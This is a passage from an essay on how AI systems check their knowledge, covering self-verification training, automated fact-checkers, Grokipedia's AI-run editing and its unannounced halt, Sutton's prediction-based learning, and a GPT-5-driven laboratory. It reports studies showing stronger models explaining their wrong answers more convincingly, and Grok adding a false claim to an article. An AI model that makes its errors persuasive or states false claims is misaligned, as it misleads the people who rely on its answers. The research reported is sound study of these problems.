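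Introspection would go further than a probe, because the model would report on its own internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for it by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, to a model while it worked and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes similar results in open models, often with no false alarms, and traces the ability to a late stage of training in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers. However, the models may only be noticing that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, injected nothing and told open models in the prompt that they were obsessed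 with a concept, and the models often reported an injection. A harder problem for checking facts is that a false date learned from many documents may not be out of place in the way an injected concept is.

### Training a model to check itself

Developers can also train a model to check its answers routinely. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called VeriFY. The model first writes an answer privately, then writes and answers a related question. With that exchange in view, it answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question agree, it gives the answer; otherwise it declines to answer.

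For example, a model might answer that moa lived in Australia. It could then ask itself which wingless birds once lived in New Zealand, answer "moa", and change its original answer to New Zealand. Since the two answers conflict, it would decline to answer.

Many of these exchanges contain false answers, so training on them could teach the model to repeat its own mistakes. To avoid this, Altinisik and colleagues excluded the false answers from the training penalty. The false claim that moa lived in Australia stayed in the model's input, but the model learned only from the steps that followed, including the decision to decline.

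They used trivia questions to test the method on eight models. The table shows the results for one model, Gemma-2-9B, as percentages of all questions. The answers in the fourth column are ones the original model had got right.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Other questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | – | 0.9 |
| Training to decline questions it had got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
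| Answering several times, declining if the answers disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.8 |

VeriFY more than halved the wrong answers and lost few right ones. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, as on AA-Omniscience, the original model scores 55 and VeriFY about 65. Training the model simply to decline questions like those it had got wrong removed more errors, but also lost so many right answers that it scored only 57. Having the model answer each question several times scored about 63, but this method needs more computation for every question and did badly with several of the smaller models.

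The abstract gives VeriFY's loss of recall as 0.4 to 5.7%, but the loss is higher in the full results. Models trained with the two best versions withheld answers to between 6% and 15% of the questions they could answer, with the largest losses in small models. The method also worked less well on other collections of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require two facts, 44% of the answers that Gemma-2-9B gave after training were still wrong.

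Training relied on an answer key made by people to determine which answers were right, and on larger models to write the related questions and decide whether the answers agreed. The trained model needs neither, but what it has learned is quite specific to that model. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on exchanges written by a model from another family, Gemma declined only 1.5% of questions.

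A gap in VeriFY's training data also limits what the model can learn. Altinisik and colleagues kept an exchange only if the original answer was right and the new one agreed with it, or the original was wrong and the new one conflicted with it. They discarded every case in which the new answer agreed with a wrong original, to avoid teaching the model contradictory lessons. Such cases still occur in use, and the model then gives the wrong answer.

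### Explanations that expose an error

A model can also explain its answer, which gives a reader or another program more to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers were mostly language models, whose judgements agreed moderately well with those of 19 students in a smaller test.

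A reader who always trusts a model that is right 90% of the time will judge 90% of its answers correctly without detecting any errors. To prevent this from counting as success, Zhu and colleagues divided the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without the explanation. Their score, which is 0.5 for random guessing, is the average share of correct judgements across the four groups, so it gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones.

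Better models did not score higher, and the most accurate often had some of the lowest scores. Better models tended to explain their wrong answers more convincingly. Training one model on people's preferences had a similar effect. When a reader had accepted a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem without an explanation, seeing the explanation led the reader to reject it 72% of the time before this training, but only 60% afterwards. Rewriting explanations to sound less certain when the model had low confidence hardly helped, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

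What did help in mathematics was comparing several attempts. A program collected other answers to the same problem from the same model, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the explanation to point this out. The score rose for all three models on both mathematics tests, by 0.02 to 0.08. Steps in a calculation depend on one another, so a slip in one attempt often leads to a visible conflict with the others. (Proofs allow a much stricter check, which a later section covers.)

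The same method had no consistent benefit on factual questions, where the change ranged from a gain of 0.04 to a loss of 0.07. An explanation of a factual answer is mostly a list of further facts, each of which also needs checking. If the model has learned one of them wrongly, its other attempts may well repeat the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues then had an outside checker mark each claim in the explanation as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and added its warnings to the text. This time, scores on factual questions rose by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models. The improvement came from information that the original model had lacked or failed to use. However, the checker was a larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had also learned most of its facts from text and could be wrong about them for the same reasons as the original model.

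## Checking facts against documents

A program can also look up a claim on the web instead of relying on a model's memory. This can expose even errors that the model makes every time.

### The steps of an automated fact-checker

A well-known early example is SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) to check long answers from language models. As in CLAIRE, a language model first splits the text into statements that each make sense alone, so "He managed the team in 1970" becomes a sentence that names the man and the team. For each statement, the model runs Google searches, reads the short extracts in the results and decides whether they support the statement. An earlier method, FActScore, checked each statement only against Wikipedia pages (*SAGE*, 2025).

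Some checkers then revise the text. FactCheck-GPT, another system from 2024, writes corrections for claims that fail the check. A correction is a new claim, so it needs to be checked too.

SAFE agreed with paid human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts, at less than a twentieth of their cost. Wei and colleagues then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. The raters made so many mistakes that agreement with them was a poor measure of SAFE's accuracy.

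*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly found that, on long factual answers, AI judges with outside tools matched the known correct verdicts more often than people did. People may have been tired or short of time, and an assertive tone can affect how many errors they notice. But the AI judges' results depended heavily on their instructions. Without the tools, GPT-4o's score rose from 63% to 78% when only the prompt and the method of reading its answer changed.

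More recent checkers read whole web pages as well as search extracts. *DailyReport* (2026), a test for AI agents that search the web and write reports, scores a report by the share of its factual claims that such a checker finds correct. It also measures whether each claim matches the page the report cites for it. The two results can differ because a report may cite the wrong page for a true claim or accurately repeat a false claim from the page it cites.

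### Errors of search and errors of judgement

A fact-checker can fail to find the right passage, or find it and misjudge it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on 621 claims from AI agents' research reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. The evidence for such claims is often spread across a long paper, so a search extract is rarely enough to judge them.

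The table shows three of the checkers, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The figures in the last column are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Checker | Right verdicts | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | 59% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 1% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83% | 12% | about 24% |

Around 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that labelled every claim "supported" would have scored higher than SAFE. SAFE's main weakness was search. Checkers of this kind read only extracts, and they tend to label a claim "unsupported" when they find nothing useful.

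GPT-Researcher, an agent that gathers and summarises many sources, found plenty of material but treated passages on the same topic as support for the exact claim. A bigger search budget did not improve its accuracy, which went from 69.1% to 68.3%.

Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to work out what a claim in it means. It then plans several different searches, summarises the documents it finds, and searches each one for details the summary left out. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it runs more searches. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised its accuracy to 87%.

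Checkers do better when the evidence is in a fixed collection than when they must search the open web. The checker in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) gave the right verdict on 95.2% of claims in a test based on Wikipedia, and on 87.3% of scientific claims in a test based on 2,064 abstracts. Part of the difference is that the open web is harder to search, but the claims in these tests are also simpler than those in a research report.

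Search also helps models answer questions in the first place. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models with and without it. These are the scores of three leading models of the time:

| Model | From memory | With search | Keeping to a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% | 62% |

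Comparisons between columns are only rough, because the columns use different sets of questions and the memory questions were hard for other models. Still, the three models' scores were much closer together with search. The last column comes from a test in which the model was given the document and wrote a long answer. None of the three scored above 70%, even though the models didn't have to search for anything. Newer models have replaced all three and probably do better.

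People find this work hard too. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from reports on their own subjects, and hid 143 claims with known verdicts among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Planted errors appeared in 120 of these claims, so the specialists must have made most of their mistakes by missing an error. They then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three successively stronger AI checkers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

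AI checkers could also review one another's verdicts, and the results were more accurate than the original verdicts. It made little difference whether the stronger checker reviewed the weaker or the reverse. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that accuracy was limited more by the evidence the checkers had found than by their skill in weighing it.

This kind of checking doesn't need a person to review each claim, which is what Sutton wanted, but with DeepFact-Eval and GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim. At that price, one pass over the roughly 2.4 billion facts in English Wikipedia would cost about $2.8 billion. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the price to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%.

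### What a search can verify about birds

"Birds have wings" is already a single claim, so a fact-checker doesn't need to split it. It searches for the sentence and finds matching passages in encyclopedias, school websites and field guides. A language model compares the passages with the claim, and the checker returns "supported".

This was a real test, because the pages could have contradicted the claim. But it established only that people have written that birds have wings, since no step involved observing a bird. The pages are still good evidence about birds, because many of the people who wrote them had seen birds or had read someone who had. The checker assumes this without checking it, as any reader of testimony does.

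The verdict also depends on what the checker searches for. A query for "birds have wings" mostly brings up pages that agree. A query for "birds without wings" brings up the moa, and the checker then has to decide whether the claim is about all birds or birds in general. Planning several different queries, as DeepFact-Eval does, makes it more likely that one will turn up an exception. But a checker looking for support could write ten queries without ever searching for a counterexample.

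The difference between "a text supports this" and "this is true" matters more for recent research than for well-known facts because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Their checker therefore also searches the wider literature. If the literature doesn't address a claim or is divided on it, the checker has no other source of evidence, because it cannot run experiments.

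### When two sources count as one

Agreement between pages is strong evidence only if their authors worked independently (see the section on contradictions). Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a certain kind of website would state it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Finding one such page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, from even to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

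A second, independent page multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. Any number of copies of the first page would leave the probability at 80%.

A checker often cannot tell whether a page is a copy. If the chance of copying is c, the second page multiplies the odds by

[c + 0.8(1 − c)] / [c + 0.2(1 − c)]

At c = 0.5 this is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86%.

A checker that finds the same statement in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, should usually count the two as about one source. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared them and found much of Grokipedia highly derivative of Wikipedia. This was true of articles with and without Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence, so a checker cannot rely on the licence to spot copies. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy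 websites* reports that over half of Grokipedia's entries largely emulate Wikipedia.

AI systems also cite pages that other AI systems wrote, such as those on Grokipedia. A March 2026 analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million.

Copying is harder to detect when AI systems write the documents used to check facts. Suppose Grok, xAI's language model, puts a false statement in a Grokipedia article. ChatGPT repeats it in an answer, and a reader puts it in a blog post. A checker that searches for the statement will find it in an encyclopedia and a blog, apparently by different authors. If Grok later finds the blog post while revising the article, the post will look like independent confirmation of Grok's own mistake.

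A checker can reduce the risk by following citations back to the earliest source and counting each origin once. This works only if every page cites its real sources. The blogger in this example might not mention ChatGPT, and ChatGPT might not have cited Grokipedia.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the most prominent attempt to have a model maintain a reference work. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with roughly 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 its landing page listed over 6 million. Grok writes and revises the articles and assembles their citations, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit. The day after the launch, Musk wrote that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

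Each suggested change goes into a queue, where Grok approves or rejects it. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes. At first most suggestions came from readers, but Grok's share jumped in December, and by February it was making more than three quarters of them. It accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. These figures come from the Tow Center, a research centre for digital journalism at Columbia University, and appear in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

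Grok therefore accepted its own suggestions no more readily than readers' suggestions, and it rejected many of its own. But the acceptance rates don't show whether it checked that the suggestions were true. In the one rejection that CJR describes, Grok had proposed adding to the article on the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the addition because the quarrel was too minor, which is a sensible editorial reason but doesn't depend on whether she had refused the interview.

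On 31 January 2026, Grok also suggested adding to Musk's article that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. This was false, as a new batch released the day before mentioned him several times. The files were public, so a checker that searched them could have refuted the statement.

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who has become one of its critics, reviewed the first version of Grokipedia and traced several of its mistakes to bad sources. He thought it lacked the judgement to question a source, particularly when sources conflicted.

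Those conflicts matter because Grok tends to rewrite the pages where they are most common. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grok was more likely to have rewritten a Wikipedia article if it had many references or editors often changed it and undid one another's changes. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* cites Indicator's figures for articles on controversial topics. 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors class as "generally unreliable", compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. Nearly 22% cite blacklisted sources, compared with 2% on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors drew up both lists and apply them to their own articles, so the comparison favours Wikipedia somewhat.

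Other mistakes came from combining facts. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the journalist who founded PolitiFact, checked the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about himself. He counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article, though he thought it dwelt on trivial events and left out criticism of his work. He also credited Grokipedia with including details missing from Wikipedia's article, which came from obscure parts of the web.

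A second article merged Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. According to the article, he played in the minor leagues for 19 years, managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, and then founded PolitiFact. A checker that splits text into single facts could pass nearly all of this, because a search for "Bill Adair managed the White Sox" finds pages that confirm it. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes this weakness, in which facts that are each true can combine into a false paragraph. To catch the error, the checker would have to verify that all the facts concern the same man.

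### Five months without changes

In spring 2026 the whole process stopped. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Ronald Robertson, of Stanford, noticed that suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. To see whether Grok was skipping only sensitive topics, they submitted a simple update saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested the same update, and none had received a decision.

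DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. They found no decisions from the previous three months, and 13,002 suggestions were still unresolved. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

Grok had stopped making its own suggestions even earlier, in stages between March and mid-April. It made 57.8% of all suggestions over the whole period. (The Tow Center's figure is higher, probably because it covers the months when Grok was most active.) People made the rest, and 13 of those people submitted nearly 40,000. The AI-maintained encyclopedia therefore relied on a good deal of unpaid human checking even while it was running.

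About 97% of the suggestions were labeled as factual updates, and before April the system had approved or carried out 76.5% of these, so spam does not explain the halt.

The record of past changes had also become unreliable. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to a specific passage. A mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have removed many of those passages, and the software then relabelled accepted edits as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week. Nine now appeared as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the article.

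Grokipedia began accepting edits again around 30 September, more than five months after it had stopped. Two days later, Alexios Mantzarlis reported in *Briefing* (Silverman, 2026) that its pages for eight of ten countries whose leaders had changed since April named the wrong head of government. The page on the United Kingdom still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

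Grok did have the news about Burnham. Camestros Felapton (2026) noted in *Slopopedia lurches back*, a short blog post from the same week, that Grokipedia now described him as prime minister. The update had reached one page but not the other. Some individual articles were also inconsistent. The SpaceX article mentioned the June share sale in its third paragraph but treated it as a future event further down. The article on the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition, named the winner of the 2026 season but also said the season had not yet begun.

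### One product or a wider problem

Many of Grokipedia's problems may reflect one company's choices, which another company could make differently. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, sees Grokipedia primarily as an ideological rival to Wikipedia. A New York Times analysis, cited by CJR, found that Musk had intervened in Grok's answers case by case. If an owner wants certain sources or conclusions, the resulting errors reveal little about how well a model can check facts. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, criticises Grokipedia's closed design, which gives readers fewer ways to take part than Wikipedia does.

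The five-month halt fits this reading best. xAI has not explained it, but Grok's suggestions stopped in stages and then everything stopped at once, which looks more like a decision or an engineering fault than a model losing its ability to judge edits. Nothing in the system raised an alarm that readers could see, so people outside the process had to notice the halt, as with Cyc's useless reasoning program.

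The errors that remained after the restart are harder to explain by ideology. xAI has no obvious reason to name the wrong president of Benin. Any search-using model of 2026 could have looked up the right one, and Grok apparently could too, but nothing made it check. According to CJR, Grok's suggestions seemed to draw on trending topics and daily news on X, so a page that nobody was discussing could stay wrong indefinitely.

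The fact-checkers described here test a claim once, on the day they run. "Keir Starmer is the prime minister" would have passed in April and failed in August. A system that maintains its own knowledge therefore needs a way to choose which claims to recheck and when. When the answer changes to Burnham, the system also has to find every other page that depends on the old answer. Doyle's truth maintenance system did this in 1979 for statements whose justifications it had recorded. Grokipedia's articles are ordinary prose, with no visible record of which sentences depend on the same fact.

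Wikipedia has no such record either, so it relies on people to update its pages. For example, one of them updated the page on the United Kingdom the day Burnham took office.

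## Checking knowledge against experience

A program that checks documents can find only what someone has already written down. Sutton wanted AI systems to get their evidence from the world instead. He proposed storing knowledge as predictions of what a system will sense if it acts in a certain way. The system can then test a prediction by taking the action and comparing what it senses with what it predicted.

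### Four choices that define a prediction

Each prediction in Sutton's March 2000 note ends with a set event, which lets a system store exactly what it knows. In his bus example, someone waiting from noon knows that a bus will come by one o'clock. A program could store this as a one-in-six chance for each ten-minute slot. But if no bus had come by 12:55, the program would still give the last slot a one-in-six chance, even though the bus is certain to come in that slot. A prediction that ends at one o'clock avoids this problem because it covers only whether the bus has come by then.

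*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) gives the idea an exact form. In reinforcement learning, a value function is the total reward an agent can expect from now on. A general value function does the same for any signal the system can measure:

q(s, a) = E[r(Sₜ₊₁) + r(Sₜ₊₂) + … + r(Sₙ) + z(Sₙ)]

The system starts in situation s at step t and takes action a. It then passes through the situations Sₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₂ and so on until the trial ends at step n. E means the average over everything that might happen. Four choices define the question:

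- π, the policy, is the way of acting after the first action.
- r is the signal to add up at each step.
- γ is the stopping condition. Each time the system reaches a new situation, the trial continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1 − γ.
- z is an amount to add at the end.

In a game, setting r to 1 for every move and z to 0 gives a prediction of how many moves are left. Setting r to 0, and z to 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, gives a prediction of who will win. In a race, the trial could stop at the finish, at the halfway point, or, for the racer's spouse, when the racer gets home for dinner.

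The system stores an estimate of the true value, q, and the estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches q. But Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that a system can rarely measure the error exactly. q is an average over many possible futures, and each trial shows only one of them.

### Learning before the trial ends

A system can start correcting an estimate after a single step. It adds the signal it has just received to its new estimate, then subtracts the old one. The result is the temporal-difference error, which *What is Reinforcement Learning for?* (2024) gives in this form:

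δ = r + γv′ − v

Here v is the old estimate and v′ is the new one. If the question includes a final amount z, the error also includes (1 − γ)z. The rule that trained TD-Gammon used the same error, with r = 0 and γ = 1 until the game ended.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and estimates how many steps it has left before it gets there. The signal r is 1 at every step, and γ is 1 until the front sensor detects the wall, when it drops to 0. The robot estimates 40 steps, moves for one step, and now estimates 36. The error is

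δ = 1 + 36 − 40 = −3

One step has passed and 36 seem to remain, so the total appears to be 37 steps instead of 40. If the learning rate is 0.3, the program changes its estimate for the first situation by 0.3 × (−3), from 40 to 39.1.

As in backgammon, only the last step compares an estimate with a real result. If the robot estimates that the wall is four steps away but reaches it on the next step, the error is 1 + 0 − 4 = −3, which uses no later estimate. Over many drives, the corrections spread back from the wall to earlier estimates.

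### A robot that learned many predictions at once

Sutton and colleagues built a system, also called Horde, to learn such predictions. It consists of many small learning programs, called demons, each of which answers one question. They ran it on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby objects. The robot could drive into walls for hours without damage.

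One demon learned to predict the time to an obstacle, as in the example above, and its predictions closely matched the results. Another learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning on carpet. The researchers then held the robot in the air, and later put it on a wooden floor. After each change, the predictions became wrong and then accurate again. The demon's only input was the speed of a wheel, so it could learn about the new surface only from its own errors, a kind of correction that Grokipedia lacked when prime ministers changed.

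A robot can act in only one way at a time, which would make learning slow if each demon needed the robot to itself. But Horde's demons can learn from short stretches in which the robot happens to act as their question requires. In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours, while eight demons each learned to maximize the reading from a different sensor. All eight came close to the best possible result. A single demon in control of the robot needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken about twice as long. In another experiment, a demon learned to find a bright light from eight and a half hours of random wandering. When the researchers put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the light, it typically turned and drove straight there.

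Sutton and colleagues also ran thousands of demons at once in real time on laptop computers, but the accuracy results they describe come from single demons and the group of eight. People chose every question the demons answered. The researchers focused almost entirely on learning predictions and said little about how a robot would use thousands of them to choose its actions.

Demons can build on one another's answers. One might learn the concept "near an obstacle" as the chance that the robot will bump into something if it moves at random for a few seconds. A second can then predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle after it follows a wall to its end. In this way, a robot might build up from sensor readings to more abstract knowledge, and perhaps to knowledge about birds.

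### "Birds have wings" for a robot with a camera

Suppose a robot has a camera, a program that detects birds and another that detects wings. Whenever the bird detector responds, the robot can make a prediction with these four parts:

- **Policy:** move around the object and keep it in view.
- **Signal:** 0 at every step.
- **Stopping condition:** stop when the wing detector responds, or after one minute.
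- **Final amount:** 1 if the wing detector has responded, otherwise 0.

The value of this prediction is the probability that the robot will detect a wing within a minute. The robot can test the prediction on any bird it meets, without a person to run the test or judge the result, so this is self-verification.

Suppose the estimate is 0.90 and the robot meets a kiwi. No wing appears within the minute, so the error is 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate drops to 0.891, a suitably small change for one bird. If the estimate also depends on size and shape, the robot can learn to expect no wings on kiwis while still expecting them on sparrows.

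But kiwis do have wings, which are tiny and hidden under their feathers. The robot has tested whether it will see wings, which can differ from whether the bird has them. Sutton accepted a similar change when a test of sitting turned "chair" into "sittable thing". For many purposes the new claim is just as useful, but it differs from the claim in the encyclopedia.

The detectors cause more trouble because they can also be wrong. Suppose every bird has visible wings, but 5% of the things the bird detector identifies as birds are wingless objects such as stones. The wing detector responds to 98% of winged things and 10% of wingless ones. The robot will detect wings in 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 93.6% of its trials. It can't tell from that figure alone whether some birds lack wings or its detectors make mistakes.

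Some mistakes would make the test worthless. For example, if the bird detector had learned to recognise birds by their wings, it would never detect a wingless bird. The prediction would then nearly always come true, and the robot could walk past a living moa without learning anything.

People could improve the detectors by labelling photographs, but then the robot would depend on their labels. The robot could instead form its own categories from its predictions. *Making Meaning* (2019) describes this freedom from hand-made categories as an attraction of predictive knowledge, but says it is unclear how well the resulting categories capture the environment. For example, a robot might group together everything that flies away when approached, which would include butterflies and leave out penguins.

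The generic also covers far more birds than any robot can observe. A robot that has examined 1,000 birds in a Canadian park has good evidence about the birds it will meet there next week. It has much weaker evidence about birds in New Zealand, and it cannot observe the moa, which are extinct. Sutton and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy by the average squared error over some mix of situations and actions, so a low error in the park would not guarantee a low error in New Zealand.

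Sutton's later work suggests a reply. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he argued that an agent's knowledge must all be approximate because the world is so much more complex than the agent, which should keep adjusting that knowledge to the part of the world it is in. On this view, the robot in the park doesn't need a claim about all birds, and it can learn again if it moves to New Zealand. That is a reasonable way to run a robot, but a biologist would still want to know whether the claim about all birds is true.

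### From Horde to OaK

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI as a whole should move toward checking knowledge against experience. They want agents that act and learn over months or years, whereas most language models handle short conversations. Such an agent would use a world model to predict the effects of its actions, and would correct the model whenever a prediction failed. For example, a health assistant might predict how joining a gym would affect someone's sleep, then compare the prediction with data from the person's watch.

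Silver and Sutton argue partly from the history of science. A system trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's physics. People got beyond both through experiments. Without such contact with the world, Silver and Sutton write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The comparison explains why agreement with text is not enough to verify knowledge, though scientific progress took many people centuries and relied heavily on written records.

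OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's plan for an agent that would choose its own questions, which Horde could not do. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines five steps by which the agent would keep adding to its knowledge. In his lectures Sutton illustrates the idea with a baby playing with toys, and a rattle makes the steps easier to follow:

1. The agent constructs a feature of its experience, such as the sound of the rattle.
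2. It sets itself the task of making the sound happen again.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of acting with a stopping point, such as shaking the rattle until it sounds.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts what will happen if it shakes the rattle.
5. It uses the model to plan, and may build new features on what it has learned.

The agent can check the model in step 4 just as Horde's demons checked their predictions, by carrying out the option and comparing the outcome with the model's prediction. No person would need to decide that rattles were worth learning about.

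So far OaK exists mainly as a design. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton admitted he cannot show large-scale examples, mainly because the field still lacks reliable continual learning. When a neural network trains on one new experience after another, the changes to its weights can destroy what it learned earlier. The network can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new units with random weights.

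In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue this. They hope to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, according to Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said their greatest ambition is a mind whose knowledge ranges from small movements to airline journeys and maintains itself. He asked "what keeps the knowledge in it correct?", which is almost how he had posed the problem in 2001. For language models, he answered that people make sure the knowledge is correct after pretraining and then freeze it.

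He also said that no system in the field learns a model of the world and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. The narrower claim is the relevant one for OaK because its agent would have to invent concepts like "rattle" before it could predict anything about them.

### Discovery as testing

In a 2026 speech, Sutton applied the same reasoning to scientific discovery. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* summarises his three requirements. A system must produce different ideas (variation), evaluate them, and keep the ones that work, which he calls selective retention. Evolution and a chess program's search both work this way.

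Sutton accepts that language models produce variation, but he thinks they lack evaluation when they work alone. A model that produces 100 ideas, one of them excellent, has discovered nothing if it cannot tell which one that is. This is the Verification Principle applied to new knowledge, and it makes the word "create" in that principle easier to defend. A system can produce a true statement by luck, but it needs a test to have a reason to keep that statement over the other 99.

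In his speech, Sutton listed several current AI systems that he considers capable of true discovery, including the Go program AlphaGo, AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Their output can be tested by playing a game, using a proof checker or running a program. Ideas in chemistry and biology are harder to test because the work has to be done in a laboratory.

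### A laboratory run by GPT-5

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built an autonomous laboratory around the language model GPT-5. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues used it to make a protein more cheaply. They made the protein without living cells, by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and a long list of chemicals. The amounts of these ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much of it each mixture produces.

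GPT-5 designed the experiments in batches. Each batch used plastic plates with 384 small wells, and each plate tested each of 78 mixtures four times, alongside samples with known amounts of protein. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the liquids and kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and an instrument measured how brightly they glowed. Software used the brightness to calculate the grams of protein and returned the results to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next batch.

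The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cheapest produced the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier result, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

The instrument's readings and a list of prices determined how well each mixture did, so no person or language model had to decide whether it looked promising. For part of the project, a second language model scored the designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs also fell in two rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, but it gives little reason to replace the instrument's readings with a model's scores.

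The measurements could also expose GPT-5's own mistakes. In one plate, it converted units wrongly, dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so the wells contained only two sugars and, with no way to make protein, produced none. Smith and colleagues found a basic design error in two of the 480 plates.

People chose the goal, and Ginkgo's staff also wrote the instructions for the robots, prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines. When GPT-5 flagged that repeats of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, staff changed several of the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 access to the web and to the paper describing the earlier record. Results improved sharply in that round, but because of these changes, the improvement can't all be attributed to GPT-5's designs. The comparison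 with the earlier record also relies on published figures, because the laboratory did not run the record mixture again.

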